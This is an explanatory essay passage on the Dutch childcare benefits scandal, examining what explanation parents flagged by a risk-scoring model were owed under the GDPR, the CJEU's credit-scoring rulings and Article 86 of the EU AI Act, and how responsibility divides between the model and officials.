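Parents asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, but the tax authorities often didn't reply. Even a willing official couldn't have explained why the model had selected a particular parent.

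"Why me?" can have several foils. A parent may want to know why officials checked her rather than her neighbour, why she had to repay €9,600 rather than €40, or why they treated her as dishonest rather than careless. The strict reading answers the second question for every parent who had to repay in full. The answer to the first differs for a parent with a high risk score, one with Ghanaian nationality and one whose childcare organisation CAF had investigated. The answer to the third question may be that her debt was above the threshold and nobody had examined her intentions.

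### What European law requires

The leading European ruling on such explanations is the Court of Justice's judgment in Case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this didn't enable her to understand her score, and the dispute over what the company had to provide went to the Court of Justice.

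The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In a case about automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). It may be appropriate to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual in Woodward's sense. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step (Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*). A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

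A suitable explanation for a parent in the Netherlands might state that her application scored 85, that officials checked every application above 80, and that 10 of her points came from not being a Dutch citizen. She would then know that officials would not have checked her application if she had been a Dutch citizen, and she could challenge the decision as discriminatory.

The GDPR might not have given her this right. Article 22, as quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), covers decisions based "solely on automated processing", and a Dutch official reviewed the applications with high scores. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it, as an official who sees a high score without reasons may do. Amnesty International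 also reports that payments were suspended as soon as the model selected an application, so the parent had a harmful decision to challenge before any official reached a conclusion. However, the GDPR has applied only since May 2018, and it lets countries restrict these rights by law for purposes such as taxation and social security.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if the decision isn't fully automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce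 or reclaim benefits.

The date from which this right applies is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the 2026 amendments moved the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules defining which systems are high-risk are in the delayed part, and an authority could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until those rules apply. Unless a court or the legislator settles the question, a parent can count on the right only from 2 December 2027.

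A system-level account alone would meet neither duty. The parent could read the whole parliamentary report and still not know her score, which of her data had raised it or whether the model had selected her. The account would be more useful under Article 86, because explaining the model's role in the procedure means saying what officials did with the score, but she would still need the main elements of the decision about her.

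An explanation of the model alone would also leave out much of what she wants to know. It could show why officials checked her, but the debt came from an interpretation of the law that isn't in the program. A complete answer would include the score, the error that the official found and the rule that led from that error to a demand for €9,600.

### The five questions

The injustice was real, but the tax authorities made the accusations, so "an algorithm falsely accused thousands of parents" is a poor description of it. The figures for people judged malicious or grossly negligent also don't show how many of them the model had selected. The 42,000 parents who had come forward as victims by June 2021 are a separate count.

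One can calculate a family's debt from the rules and its records. Deriving the number of victims would also require knowing how many families made errors and how officials chose whom to check.

There is good evidence that a milder interpretation would have prevented the largest debts, because it would have changed the calculation for every family. Removing the citizenship indicator would have changed who faced a check, but nobody can tell from the inquiry's figures how many parents it would have spared.

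The records show that the model was not the only cause. They also suggest that no single actor directed what happened, since several ministries, the tax authorities and the courts helped to keep the strict reading in place. But officials deliberately chose both to adopt that reading and to stop payments to groups, so the records don't support the claim that nobody chose any of it.

A legislator who asks how to prevent another such scandal gets a useful answer, which includes adding a hardship clause, making repayments proportionate and having someone independent decide objections. But a parent who wants to clear her name needs her own file, and if it contains no reason for the accusation, the authorities have no explanation to give her.
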